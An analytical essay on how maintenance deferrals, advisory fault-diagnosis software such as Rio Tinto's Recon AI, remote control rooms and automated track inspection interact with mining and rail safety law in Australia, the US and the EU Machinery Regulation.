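Rio Tinto has built a tool called Recon AI to diagnose locomotive faults after they happen. When a driverless train breaks down, staff often have to drive out and recover it, and they write up what they found. Workshop staff later record what they diagnosed and replaced. According to iTnews' *Rio Tinto AI tool aids defect elimination in rail operations*, Recon AI combines these notes with logs and alarms and uses Anthropic's Claude models to assign each fault to a component and a type of failure. It shows engineers its reasoning and the records it retrieved.

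Recon AI's results help Rio Tinto decide which recurring faults to fix first. Engineers carry out the projects, and the tool then measures whether they worked. The public account by Milan Pareek, the Rio Tinto data scientist who presented the tool, does not suggest that it can issue a work order, postpone a repair or return a locomotive to service, so its role appears to be only advisory.

The tool's advice still affects which faults engineers look at. Pareek said its accuracy on locomotive faults had risen from 80% in an early trial to 96% in production, so it would misclassify about 40 faults in every 1,000. If the errors were spread evenly across components, the ranking would hardly change. But if one component caused 20 of the 1,000 faults and the tool attributed 15 of those to other parts, overall accuracy could still be 96% while the recurring fault appeared only five times. Engineers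 could check for such errors by classifying a sample of each component's faults by hand. The check will matter more as Rio Tinto extends the tool to ore cars, port conveyors and signalling, because signalling keeps the trains apart.

The next step is a work order, the instruction to do a job, and software can already open one. Australian Mining's *Smarter tyre systems for haul road management* describes a Kal Tire product that uses thermal cameras to find hot spots in haul truck tyres. Its alerts go automatically into a work-order system, where condition-monitoring staff assess them. Hancock Prospecting, which owns the Roy Hill mine, has a similar tool for its railway, TrackDefectX, which according to Australian Mining detects cracks and other rail defects in real time.

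### Who postpones a repair

A planner decides when the workshop will do each maintenance job, based on the available parts and workers and what the mine has to produce that week, and may ask to defer it. State law requires people appointed to particular positions to make some maintenance decisions, and the maker's manual usually sets the first service interval. Mining companies do not appear to publish who may approve a deferral or how often deferrals are approved.

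American railways follow a more public procedure for track. A decision by the US rail regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), lets them replace some human inspections with machine measurements if they follow set steps for every defect a machine finds.

| Step | Rio Tinto locomotive fault | US track defect found by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Software records it, and field crews add notes | Software on a measuring vehicle records it |
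| Diagnosis | Recon AI proposes a component, and engineers can check its reasoning | A qualified person confirms the defect or rejects it as an error |
| Priority | Recon AI helps engineers rank projects | The regulator's rules set it, according to how far trains must slow down |
| Work order and planning | Not public | The railway plans the work, and staff must measure the defect on site |
| Deferral | Not public | The railway must protect the track within 24 hours, for example with a lower speed limit |
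| Return to service | Not public | A speed limit imposed for a defect stays until the repair is done |

Under the American procedure, a reading counts as a defect unless a qualified person rejects it, so someone has to take responsibility for not acting on it. If a reading counted only once confirmed, a busy reviewer could postpone a repair by not opening the file.

The 24-hour deadline starts when the reviewer validates the data, not when the machine records it. The regulator requires review without unreasonable delay but sets no number of hours. A railway with three days of unread data might therefore argue that it had met every deadline. A time stamp on the original reading would at least show an investigator how long the data had waited.

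When a mining company ranks its maintenance work, a job near the bottom of the list can miss one weekly plan after another without anyone deciding to postpone it. If software produced the ranking, it has in effect deferred the job, even though its role is only advisory. A simple remedy would be to have the planner sign off by name when a job misses a second weekly plan.

No public investigation appears to have traced an accident to maintenance postponed by software. This is only partly reassuring, because published accounts of accidents with driverless machines rarely describe the machines' maintenance history. Nobody has said publicly, for instance, whether any work was overdue on the Rio Tinto train that broke apart in May 2024.

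### The arithmetic of a 100-hour delay

Engineers often use a formula called the Weibull distribution to estimate when parts will fail. The chance that a part has failed by age t is

1 − e^(−(t/η)^β)

where η, the scale, is the age by which about 63% of parts have failed, and β, the shape, describes how failures change with age. With a shape above 1, parts become more likely to fail as they get older. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real component.

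If a part's life follows a Weibull distribution with a scale of 1,000 hours and a shape of 3, and the part has survived to its scheduled replacement at 500 hours, its chance of failing in the next 100 hours is 1 − e^(−(0.6³ − 0.5³)), or 8.7%. For a new part the chance is 1 − e^(−0.1³), or 0.1%. A mine that defers the replacement by 100 hours on all 50 of its trucks should expect about 4.35 failures in that time, compared with 0.05 if it replaces the parts on schedule.

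Not every deferral is reckless. Suppose each truck works 6,000 hours a year, and mechanics patch a failed part without making it as good as new. Replacing the part every 600 hours instead of every 500 saves two planned replacements per truck per year and adds about 0.66 failures. If a failure costs less than three planned replacements, the longer interval is cheaper. That may be a good trade for a pump whose failure stops the truck safely, but it is a very bad one for a brake, so the planner needs to know which kind of part is being deferred.

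The planner also has to know the shape parameter. If it is 1, a part's chance of failing does not depend on its age, so the old part and the new one would both have a 9.5% chance of failing in the next 100 hours. Scheduled replacement would achieve nothing and could be deferred without adding risk. Some electronic parts behave roughly like this. A mine that applies one rule to all its parts will replace some of them needlessly and run others too long.

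Condition monitoring can improve on these averages. If readings show that a bearing is running cool and smoothly at 500 hours, its chance of failing soon is probably well below 8.7%, and deferring may be right. But a temperature sensor may not detect a crack until very late, so a good reading justifies a deferral only for failures the sensor can detect.

### Approvals that add up

One deferral often leads to another, because the workshop is still busy 100 hours later. The table extends the example to five deferrals in a row.

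| Deferral | Chance of failure during this deferral, if the part has survived so far | Total chance of failure since 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 600 hours | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 600 to 700 hours | 11.9% | 19.6% |
| 700 to 800 hours | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| 800 to 900 hours | 19.5% | 45.3% |
| 900 to 1,000 hours | 23.7% | 58.3% |

Five supervisors on five shifts could each postpone maintenance by 100 hours. The first accepts an 8.7% risk of failure. Each of the others sees that the part survived the previous delay, and may take this as evidence that the delay was safe. Nobody has agreed to the 58% risk of failure over the full 500 hours. In most organisations, a request to accept that risk would go to somebody senior, who would refuse it.

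Risk also builds up across parts. If a truck has ten overdue jobs, each with a 2% chance of causing a failure before the next service, the chance of at least one failure is about 18%. Each postponement looks trivial, and a different person may have approved each one.

The Wilpinjong dozer collision shows how this can happen without any reckless decision. Somebody had let the excavator work with its positioning system out of order. It is unclear whether a repair would have put the excavator on the dozers' map, but the decision would have looked much riskier if considered together with that day's other weaknesses, such as the missing stretch of earth bank.

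Where no rule limits rail wear, a railway can keep using a rail year after year as it gets thinner, and no one has to sign for a deferral because replacement is never overdue. In September 2021, an Amtrak passenger train derailed at Joplin, Montana, killing three people and injuring 49. According to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*, federal investigators blamed worn rail in part, along with other defects that an inspector for the railway company BNSF had probably missed because of workload. Investigators had asked the regulator to limit rail wear after a 1980 derailment in Kentucky, and a 1998 study sponsored by the regulator found that limits would improve safety, but the regulator had still set none.

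A mine could prevent most of this with a register that lists all the overdue jobs on a machine together and shows how many times each has been deferred. A second request to defer work on a safety-critical part should go to someone more senior than the person who approved the first, and they should see the total risk since the original due date. This would slow some decisions, but only on machines that already had a backlog.

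### The Implats locomotives

The collision at Impala Platinum (Implats) on 24 July 2026 was the second fatal accident that month involving locomotives with sensors, after one on 6 July, according to Daily Maverick. The locomotives had both drivers and collision protection. Company spokesman Johan Theron said the protection would cut out "even if the operator wants to drive into another loco". It did not cut out, so the company asked whether staff had maintained it.

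A locomotive with a failed motor stops, but one with a failed proximity sensor runs normally until it comes near another locomotive, so only a test reveals the fault beforehand. Suppose a sensor fails at random once every 10,000 hours on average. If staff test it every 500 hours, it will be out of action about 2.5% of the time, because a fault lasts on average half the interval between tests. If the tests slip to every 1,000 hours, the figure is about 5%. Production staff would notice no difference, so it is very easy to approve postponing a test. Drivers who trust the protection may also take less care.

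The Minerals Council, which represents South Africa's mining companies, gave Daily Maverick its yearly counts of deaths involving rail-bound equipment. The totals for all mining deaths come from *Mining safety lessons for SA from Canada and Australia* (Arendse, 2026).

| Year | Deaths involving rail-bound equipment | All mining deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8 | – |
| 2023 | 2 | 55 |
| 2024 | 2 | 42 |
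| 2025 | 6 | 41 |
| 2026, to about the end of July | 4 | 33 |

The rise from two deaths to six could be partly chance, but deaths across the industry barely changed between 2024 and 2025, so rail equipment's share rose from about 5% to about 15%. The 2026 totals are disputed. In July, the mineworkers' union AMCU put the national figure at 35, not 33, and counted seven deaths at Rustenburg where the company counted six, according to Bizcommunity's *No safety in numbers* (2026). By November, the union's national count had reached 60, after a locomotive worker died at Harmony Gold's Mponeng mine, according to Head Topics' *Harmony Gold reports ninth on-duty death in 2026* (2026). The union wants locomotives to have reliable systems that detect people and stop the locomotive automatically.

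Dushendra Naidoo, the Minerals Council's head of safety, said the main issue was human error and attributed it to a lack of maintenance or understanding of the protection systems. That term is fair only if it includes the people who scheduled the maintenance and decided on the training. Most readers will think of the driver, who probably had no way of knowing that a sensor had failed.

Business Day's *Grim six months triggers week-long safety reset at Implats Rustenburg* (2026) quotes Moses Motlhageng, head of the Rustenburg operation, as promising that staff would return from the July shutdown to rail equipment that had been "thoroughly reassessed and reverified". Checking every machine is the safest response, but it may mean the company could not tell from its records which locomotives had working protection. Implats also planned to work with the maker on better technology and to bring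 in outside specialists.

No findings on either accident appear to be public, so it is unclear whether anyone postponed maintenance on the sensors. The group's safety record has not improved since. Peyper (2026), in *Implats records nine fatalities in 15 months amid safety setbacks*, reported five deaths in the quarter that began in July.

South Africa's chief inspector of mines, David Msiza, said in the Sunday Times' *Safety reset for mines after fatalities amid high metal prices* (2026) that accidents have tended to increase when metal prices rise, as some operations move into unsafe areas to take advantage. Msiza did not mention maintenance, but high prices probably affect it too. When platinum is expensive, each hour a locomotive spends in the workshop costs more, so planners will be most tempted to postpone maintenance when the equipment is busiest.

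### Machines in place of track inspectors

American railways want to cut back on track inspections done by eye, which rules dating from 1971 require twice a week on most busy track. The railways also have machines that measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails and how level they are, often from ordinary moving trains.

The Federal Railroad Administration has changed its position on automated track inspection several times. It approved trials in 2018 and let BNSF expand its own in 2021, then refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022 and ended the other trials. According to Aii, an advocacy group that supports automated inspection, a federal appeals court found the agency's reasons for a denial in BNSF's case "arbitrary and capricious". A working group met 11 times without reaching agreement. In 2024 the agency proposed a rule to ensure that automated inspections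 would not eliminate jobs, according to Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*.

In April 2025, the railways' trade association asked to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. The railways said that tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern had shown that safety improved even at that level, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. Unions objected, and a group of senators warned against becoming "overly reliant on technology" in a letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025). On 5 December 2025, the agency allowed railways to cut visual inspections to once a week for five years, with a machine inspection at least once a month.

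The agency also refused the railways' request for more time to make repairs, which would have given them 48 hours to deal with the most serious geometry defects and 72 hours for the rest. It requires them to protect the track immediately for the most serious defects and within 24 hours for the others. If a group of lines has more than 2 defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 serious defects, the railway must go back to two visual inspections a week until the rates improve. The trade association had wanted a two-month grace period.

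Railways could manipulate a target like this. A defect counts only if the track is too poor for its current speed limit, so a railway could lower the limit just before the measuring train came through and raise it again afterwards. The agency forbids this, and railways must be able to show a record of the repair before they lift a speed restriction. Mines that set targets for overdue maintenance need a similar rule, because they could easily make a job no longer overdue by changing its due date.

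The trade association says automated inspection has cut geometry defects by 90% in some cases, according to an opinion column, FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*. The track workers' union says the machines can detect only 26% of all track defects. Both claims can be true. If geometry defects make up 26% of the total, cutting them by 90% reduces all defects by about 23%, which is valuable but leaves most defects to human inspectors.

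When inspections are less frequent, defects that only a person can find go unnoticed for longer. If a tie breaks at a random moment, an inspector who comes twice a week will find it after a little under two days on average, and one who comes weekly will find it after three and a half. Weekly inspection doubles the average exposure to these defects, which may or may not take months to become dangerous.

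Human inspection is also imperfect. Fortune (2024) reported that a federal study of railcar inspections found railways allowed an average of 1 minute 38 seconds per car when a federal inspector was watching and about 44 seconds when nobody was. Each side of a car has at least 90 points to check, so in 44 seconds an inspector would have less than half a second per point even if they checked only one side. A machine measures the same way whether or not anyone is watching, which is a good reason to use machines alongside human inspectors.

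Evidence from the new arrangement is still thin. The rail company CSX planned to start using it in July 2026 on more than 3,000 miles of route. A Norfolk Southern line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, became eligible on 2 August, and trains derailed nearby on 11 August and 23 October. These derailments may not reflect the new arrangement, because the company says it has not reduced human inspections in the region, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). WPSU's *Third train derailment this year near Horseshoe Curve* (2026) reports two derailments there earlier in the year, one with a mechanical cause and one caused by the track. A clean record at Altoona would not have helped the railways' case either, because under the agency's terms, data from a railway that has kept all its human inspections cannot be used to show that cutting them is safe.

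## What safety law requires of mine and railway operators

American railways need a regulator's continuing permission to inspect their track by eye less often. Most of the decisions described so far need no such permission. A mining company in Western Australia can redraw a haul road or give a controller more trucks without asking the state first. Australian law places a broad safety duty on the company and leaves inspectors and courts to judge whether its choices met that duty.

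### Who owes the duty

Most Australian states base their safety law on the model Work Health and Safety Act. Western Australia's version took effect on 31 March 2022, according to WorkSafe WA's *ThinkSafe vol. 4 no. 1 July 2022* (2022). The main duty falls on whoever runs a business, which in mining is nearly always a company. It must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the safety of the workers it engages and any other workers whose activities it influences or directs. It must also avoid putting anyone else at risk. In a case against a business called R.G.R., the duty extended to a member of the public on a public road, according to *WA safety update*, an article by the law firm HWL Ebsworth. The same reasoning should protect a motorist at one of Rio Tinto's level crossings.

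"Reasonably practicable" has a statutory meaning. A court considers how likely the harm was, how bad it could be, what the company knew or should have known, and what ways of reducing the risk were available. It then considers cost, including whether it was grossly disproportionate to the risk. A mine operator whose trucks have already slid on wet ramps would struggle to argue that it did not know of the danger.

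Several companies can owe a duty over the same matter, and each must do what its influence and control allow. Nobody can transfer a duty. A mining company that hires a contractor to run its control room therefore keeps its own duty, and the contractor has one too. The law also disregards any agreement that purports to remove a company's control. At a July 2026 meeting of the Work Health and Safety Commission (2026), which advises the Western Australian government, an official said that some less mature companies think they can "contract away" their responsibilities.

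Western Australia also puts a duty on businesses that sell safety services, such as a consultant who assesses the risks of a new haulage system. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their services do not put people at the workplace at risk. Commission members disagreed about whether this rule has improved the services or only led some providers to withdraw them on legal advice.

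Company officers have a personal duty of due diligence. An officer is a director, or someone who takes part in decisions affecting the whole business or a substantial part of it. Officers must take reasonable steps to:

- keep their knowledge of safety matters up to date;
- understand the company's operations and their hazards;
- see that the company has the resources and processes to control the risks;
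- see that it receives information about incidents and responds in time;
- see that it has processes for meeting its legal duties;
- verify that people actually use those resources and processes.

A director should know that people in Perth open and close roads they cannot see, and should have asked how those people check the roads, but does not have to know whether a particular ramp is wet. A court can convict an officer even if the company has not been convicted.

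It is harder to tell whether middle managers are officers. In 2015, after a truck driver was electrocuted on a construction site, a court in the Australian Capital Territory found that the project manager who ran the site was not an officer, because the manager had not taken part in decisions about the business as a whole. The supervisor of a truck control room may also have only an ordinary worker's duty to take reasonable care and follow reasonable instructions, despite having a great deal of influence over safety.

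Mines also have named statutory posts. WorkSafe WA lists five key ones, including the site senior executive, the quarry manager and the managers of underground mines. The mine operator appoints people to these posts. WorkSafe WA's *Managing statutory positions on mine sites* explains that the site senior executive controls and manages the mine so that it complies with the law, and must be located at or near it.

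### Reopening a road from Perth

Suppose rain closes a ramp at a Pilbara mine. Two hours later, a controller in Perth, who is employed by a labour-hire company, hears over the radio that the ramp has dried out. The controller reopens it in the software at the normal speed limit, though nobody has inspected it. The first truck down the ramp slides and hits a grader, whose driver works for a road maintenance contractor.

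| Who | Duty | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Mining company | Main duty to everyone involved | It let controllers reopen wet roads without an inspection |
| Labour-hire company | Main duty, as far as its influence goes | It supplied a controller without the training the job needed, or ignored complaints about workload |
| Grader contractor | Main duty to its driver | It never agreed with the mine how drivers would learn of a reopening |
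| Officers of each company | Due diligence | They never asked how the control room verified road conditions |
| Site senior executive | Control and management of the mine | They accepted a procedure with no check on the ground |
| Controller | Reasonable care | They ignored a rule or a clear warning |

The mining company is the most likely defendant. Under the model Act, a court treats what employees and agents do within their jobs as the company's own conduct, so the command from Perth counts as the company's. But the controller's mistake would not by itself prove an offence. In *Kirk*, a 2010 case about a farm manager who died when a vehicle overturned, the High Court of Australia held that a prosecutor has to identify the measure the business should have taken. Here the prosecutor would probably allege that the company should have required a field officer to inspect the ramp before anyone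 reopened it. The company would win if it had such a rule, trained people in it and enforced it, and the controller broke it anyway.

Failing to meet the duty is an offence even if nobody is hurt, and a more serious one if it exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury. An inspector could therefore act after a near miss, or after finding the procedure on a routine visit. An improvement notice would give the company a deadline for fixing the procedure, while a prohibition notice would immediately stop trucks from using the ramp. For a ramp in use, a prohibition notice addressed to the mining company is the obvious choice, because the company can stop the trucks whoever employs the controller.

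Western Australia has no on-the-spot fines for safety offences, unlike the other states that have adopted the model Act. The Work Health and Safety Commission supports introducing them. A fine would be a better response than prosecution to a missing inspection record, but it would be far too small to influence how a large mining company staffs its control room.

The weak point in this arrangement is the site senior executive's authority over controllers. The law gives the executive control of the mine and requires them to stay near it, but the person who reopens the road may answer to a manager in Perth. A mine can deal with this by stating in writing that controllers act under the executive's authority and that anyone the executive names can keep a road closed. Without such a rule, the executive would be answerable for commands they did not know about.

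### The code that excludes remote operations centres

The 2015 code of practice on autonomous mining does not cover remote operations centres, though it would be the natural place for a rule about reopening roads. The Department of Mines and Petroleum also excluded unmanned aircraft, remote-controlled machines, underground coal mines and anything that runs on fixed infrastructure such as rails. It does not explain these exclusions in the foreword.

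Leaving out the centres is odd, because the department expected a mine's plan for an autonomous project to describe its central control room. The department also listed a remote restart "from a position without appropriate situational awareness" as a possible risk.

The exclusion has limited effect, because a code does not create the duty. Courts may treat a code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and rely on it when deciding what was reasonably practicable, and inspectors may cite it in notices. A company may use a method other than the code's if it is at least as safe. For a centre in Perth, the exclusion only means that a prosecutor lacks a convenient standard for judging the company's conduct. The prosecutor could still point out that in 2015 the industry helped to write a warning about remote restarts.

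The larger problem is that the Department of Mines and Petroleum issued its code under the Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994, which the Work Health and Safety Act 2020 and the 2022 mines regulations have since replaced. The code's official web page, last updated in February 2025, still refers to the 1994 Act, but ABLIS, a government directory for businesses, lists the *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice* under the new law. The state evidently still considers the code useful, though neither page shows whether a minister has approved it under the 2020 Act.

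The code tells mines to report a machine that fails to stop when the control room commands it, or one that starts without an "all clear", but not one that fails to start. It ties these instructions to sections of the 1994 Act, so each mine has to work out the current equivalents itself. The code also says that a company adding driverless machines to an existing mine should submit an addendum to its project management plan, again under the old law.

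There appears to be no public plan to revise the code. In December 2025, members of the Work Health and Safety Commission (2026) heard about a proposed information sheet on the safe development of autonomous systems in all kinds of workplace. The sheet would set out principles and be easy to update, since the technology changes quickly. At its July 2026 meeting, the commission had not yet decided which codes to work on first.

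An information sheet is a reasonable way to give technical advice, but it would not have an approved code's standing in court. Changing technology is also a poor reason to leave basic rules out of a code, because the rules on who may reopen a road and who must inspect it first will not change with the next software release. The state could put these rules in a short code and the rest in an information sheet.

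In the meantime, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's August 2026 code on mine traffic may be more useful for the ramp. Its rules on changes apply to the mine's roads, so they should apply wherever the person making the change sits.

### Queensland and New South Wales

| State | Most relevant text | Legal force | Remote control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 2015 code on autonomous mining | Evidence in court | Excluded |
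| New South Wales | 2020 guideline on autonomous machines | Advice | General duty applies |
| Queensland | Mining safety Acts, amended in 2024 | Binding | Staff have duties of their own |

Queensland, which has separate safety Acts for its mines, has gone furthest. Queensland Parliament's *Resources Safety and Health Legislation Amendment Act 2024* brought remote operating centres off the mine site into the law, which the Queensland Government said would clarify who has to manage their risks. People who work at such a centre must be fit for work, follow the mine's safety procedures, obey safety instructions from its supervisors and pass on information that others need to protect themselves. These rules took effect on 1 September 2024, according to *The RSHLA Act 2024*, a summary by the state's mining safety regulator, RSHQ. Since 1 March 2025, mines have also had to train the centres' operational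 staff and include the centres in their safety management systems.

Under the Act, a centre may supply information that people at the mine use to make decisions, or operate machines under the direction of the site senior executive or supervisors there. This puts the site in charge, so a controller would need its authority to reopen a road in a Queensland coal mine. The site senior executive must also stay at or near the mine, and may be away for at most 14 days at a time.

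Under this definition, a centre whose staff direct the mine on their own authority may not count as a remote operating centre. Its staff would then no longer have some of the specific duties, such as the duty to follow the supervisors' safety instructions, because they had overstepped their role. A wider provision would still require anyone who may affect safety at the mine, including people who are not there, to take reasonable steps to protect others. The Clean Economy Jobs, Resources and Transport Committee's parliamentary report, *Resources Safety and Health Legislation Amendment Bill 2024* (2024), had recommended keeping the scope broad while still naming the remote staff.

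Queensland mines must also identify their critical controls, which are those whose failure would greatly increase the risk of a serious event even if every other control worked. They had until 1 June 2026 to comply. The safety bubble that staff removed before the December 2019 near miss seems an obvious example. But each coal mine operator sets its own threshold for a serious event, so an operator that sets a high one can keep its list short.

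In New South Wales, the 2020 guideline on driverless machines is still only advice. Since 1 July 2026, businesses there have had to follow an approved code of practice or show that their own method is at least as safe, according to Mondaq's *WHS Reform And Psychosocial Risk*. That rule would cover the guideline only if the state turned it into an approved code.

### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

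New South Wales has also passed the first Australian safety law aimed at software that manages work. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which is broad enough to cover an autonomous haulage system. The law received assent on 18 February 2026, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*.

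One New South Wales amendment states that a business's main duty covers the risks of using digital work systems. This mostly confirms existing law, since a mine already had to manage the risks of its trucks. *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from Digital Work Systems* (McDonald, 2026) quotes the state's minister for work health and safety, Sophie Cotsis, as saying that if businesses delegate tasks to an algorithm that causes harm, "managers are responsible for the human impact".

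A separate duty covers software that allocates work to people. The business must consider whether the software creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive monitoring or unlawful discrimination. The concern about excessive workloads fits a truck control room well, although Parliament seems to have been thinking of warehouses and delivery apps. If the haulage software passes every stopped truck to one controller, it is allocating work, and the company would have to ask whether 25 trucks are too many for that person.

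The law would also let union officials with entry permits require a business to help them inspect a digital system when they suspect a breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. They can already inspect such systems, but they learn little from looking at haulage software if nobody has to explain its change log.

Most of this was not yet in force in June 2026. Only the provisions for writing guidelines on the inspection power had started, according to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*. The regulator must hold four to six weeks of public consultation before it publishes those guidelines, and the rest cannot start until at least a month after publication. LegalVision's *WHS And OHS Regulatory Update* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, says that unions already have the new power. The regulator's account is more reliable, and there appears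 to be no later official announcement of a start date.

A national law may follow eventually. Hall & Wilcox's *Model WHS Laws Best Practice Review Has Landed* (2026) reports that a review of the model laws made 21 recommendations, including a national strategy for the safety risks of artificial intelligence. Ministers must agree to the recommendations, and each state must then change its own law.

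### Railways need accreditation

A railway, unlike a mine's truck fleet, needs a regulator's permission to operate. Under the Rail Safety National Law, a company must be accredited by ONRSR before it runs trains or manages track, unless it is exempt. It must show that it has the competence and capacity to manage the risks, and that it has a safety management system covering its operations. Accreditation applies to particular operations, so a company may have to apply for a variation to change them substantially. Rio Tinto needed ONRSR's approval before it could run its trains without drivers.

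Each accredited company keeps its own duty, and accreditation does not shift responsibility to the regulator. At Oonoomurra in 2022, for example, Queensland Rail, Qube and Aurizon each had to manage the risk of a collision. General work safety law also applies to railways.

ONRSR can attach conditions to an accreditation, suspend it or revoke it, for all or part of the railway. It must normally give the company notice and a chance to respond, but if there is an immediate and serious risk to safety, it can suspend the accreditation at once for up to six weeks. It can also issue improvement and prohibition notices.

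Suspending an operator's whole accreditation would stop its ore trains, so it is a powerful threat but a clumsy remedy for one bad procedure. A condition forbidding the on-site override on any driverless train would have been a more proportionate response to the Pilbara collision of May 2024, but there is no public sign that ONRSR imposed one. Rio Tinto itself reportedly suspended the override, but a company can reverse its own suspension more easily than a regulator's condition.

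The rail law also regulates control room staff more closely. Controlling trains counts as rail safety work, wherever the person sits, so the railway must assess train controllers' competence and have programmes for their health, fatigue, and drug and alcohol use. A truck controller with 25 trucks and no relief for six hours is protected only by the general duty and whatever the mine has adopted. There is little obvious reason for such different rules, except that train control is a much older job.

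### The American rule

Under the US Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a mine operator is liable for any violation of a safety standard at its mine, whether or not it was at fault. If a worker breaks a federal standard, the operator must pay a penalty even if it trained and supervised the worker properly and forbade what they did, though this care reduces the amount. Directors, officers and agents are personally liable if they knowingly authorised, ordered or carried out a violation. Ordinary miners face almost no penalties under the Act, except for smoking where it is forbidden.

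This would make the first step after a control-room mistake much simpler, because the mine operator could not avoid a citation by blaming the controller or a labour-hire firm. Inspectors can also cite contractors.

But there has to be a standard to violate, because the Act, unlike Australian law, contains no general duty to keep a mine safe. The standards assume that people drive the machines. One requires operators of mobile equipment to keep control of it while it is moving, but it is unclear whether the operator of a driverless truck is the controller, the company or nobody. Another requires a competent person to examine each working place before miners start work there. A company might argue that this doesn't cover a ramp used only by driverless trucks, because no miners work there.

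In the ramp example, an American inspector would have an easy case if a standard covered the reopening, but might have no case for a penalty if none did. An Australian inspector could always rely on the general duty, but might have to argue about what was reasonable. The Australian approach is better suited to machines that rule-makers did not foresee, while the American one is better at stopping a company from passing blame down to its workers. A country could combine them by keeping the general duty and adding a few strict rules for control rooms, such as requiring a named person to approve the reopening of each road.

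### A control room across the border

A mine in the Pilbara and a control room 1,500 kilometres away in Perth are under the same state law. The distance slows an investigation, but an inspector can enter both workplaces, question people and demand records.

If the control room were in Brisbane, a Western Australian inspector would not have the same powers there. The inspector could still stop the trucks at the mine, require the mining company to produce records, and ask Queensland's regulator for help. A national review in 2018 recommended clarifying that regulators can obtain information from outside their own state, which suggests there was some doubt. Railways avoid much of this difficulty because ONRSR works under a national law.

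A Western Australian court would still have jurisdiction over the controller if the control room moved to Brisbane. Under the state's Criminal Code, only one element of an offence generally has to occur in the state, and a truck endangering someone in the Pilbara would probably meet that requirement. Australian courts can also have a summons served in another state.

Enforcement would be much harder if the control room were in another country. An Australian inspector has no power to enter a control room in Singapore, for example, or to make its staff answer questions. Extradition is usually available only for offences that carry at least a year in prison, and most safety offences carry only a fine. A controller abroad who made a careless mistake would in practice be safe from prosecution unless they came to Australia.

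The state could still prosecute the mining company, because its mine, equipment and site senior executive are all there. The company cannot transfer its duty, so it could not defend itself by saying that a foreign subsidiary had opened the road. The prosecutor's difficulty would be getting evidence, because the screen recordings, the radio log and the only people who knew why the controller acted might all be overseas.

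In the United States, a regulator's power to inspect a remote control room would depend largely on whether the room counts as part of the mine. The 1977 Act's definition of a mine includes facilities used in the work of extracting minerals, so a regulator could argue that it covers a control room in another state. The argument seems sound for a room that directs trucks all day, but weaker for an office that only analyses their data. In either case, it would not give an American inspector any power in a room abroad.

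A state could solve most of these problems by requiring the company to keep a live copy of the control room's records in the state and to have someone on site with the authority and equipment to stop every machine. An inspector who issued a prohibition notice could then have the trucks stopped from the pit, without waiting for an answer from another country.

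## What machine makers must build in and answer for

A mining company can write rules for its controllers, but it usually can't change what a truck does when its radio link returns, or which commands the control room's software offers. The maker decides these things, often years before the truck reaches the mine. Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act requires designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers to make machinery safe so far as is reasonably practicable, but it has no specific rules for driverless machines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, includes such rules and applies from 20 January 2027.

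The Regulation does not apply in China or Australia, where most driverless haul trucks work, but it still matters there because makers that also sell in Europe may prefer to build one version for all markets. It covers off-road trucks, drills and dozers, as well as locomotives for underground work, like those that collided at Implats. It excludes vehicles on rail networks, so a European version of AutoHaul would fall under railway law.

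### The directive that assumed a driver

The Regulation replaces a directive from 2006, two years before the first commercial driverless fleets started work. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) explains that the directive assumed a driver or operator who rode on the machine, accompanied it or guided it by remote control. The directive set no requirements for driverless machines.

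Rules about visibility from the driving position or a brake within the driver's reach protect people only if a driver is on board. The directive's general rules on control systems still applied to driverless trucks, but it set no requirements for what a person in a control room must be able to see.

The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions, within its operating area, without permanent interaction with an operator. The supervisor, who at a mine is the controller, is responsible for watching it. The supervisory function lets the supervisor receive information and alerts, and give a limited set of orders, through a device.

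### What the supervisor must see and may do

Section 3.2.4 of the Regulation's Annex III requires that the supervisor have a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in the area where it travels and works. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The display at Wilpinjong would probably not have met these requirements, because the software treated a slot as empty while an excavator was working in it.

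The supervisory function may let a person only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.

Taken literally, this leaves out much of a truck controller's job, such as assigning trips, setting speed zones and tipping loads remotely. Makers will probably argue that separate fleet-management software handles those tasks. That argument seems reasonable for assigning a trip, because the truck still protects itself on the way. It is weak for a command that removes a safety bubble, because the Regulation also requires the control system to perform its safety functions itself, even when someone gives an order remotely. Driving a machine by joystick falls under other rules, which require the machine to stop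 automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time.

Read literally, the wording also has the odd result that a supervisor whose cameras fail could not stop the machine. Elsewhere, the Regulation requires that nothing impede stopping, so a sensible maker would block the start and move commands but leave the stop command working.

The machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive, so a truck that loses contact with its control room has to stop. But the rule applies to the supervisory function rather than the supervisor. If the controller leaves the room with the screens on, the function is arguably still active, and the Regulation's definition allows supervision that is not permanent. It sets no maximum absence and no limit on the number of machines per supervisor.

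The Regulation neither limits how many trucks one person may supervise nor requires makers to state a limit. Its closest provision is a general requirement that makers reduce fatigue and stress, partly by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A maker could act on this by stating a maximum number of trucks in the instructions. A mine that exceeded it would then be using the trucks in a way their maker had not intended, which would be difficult to explain after an accident.

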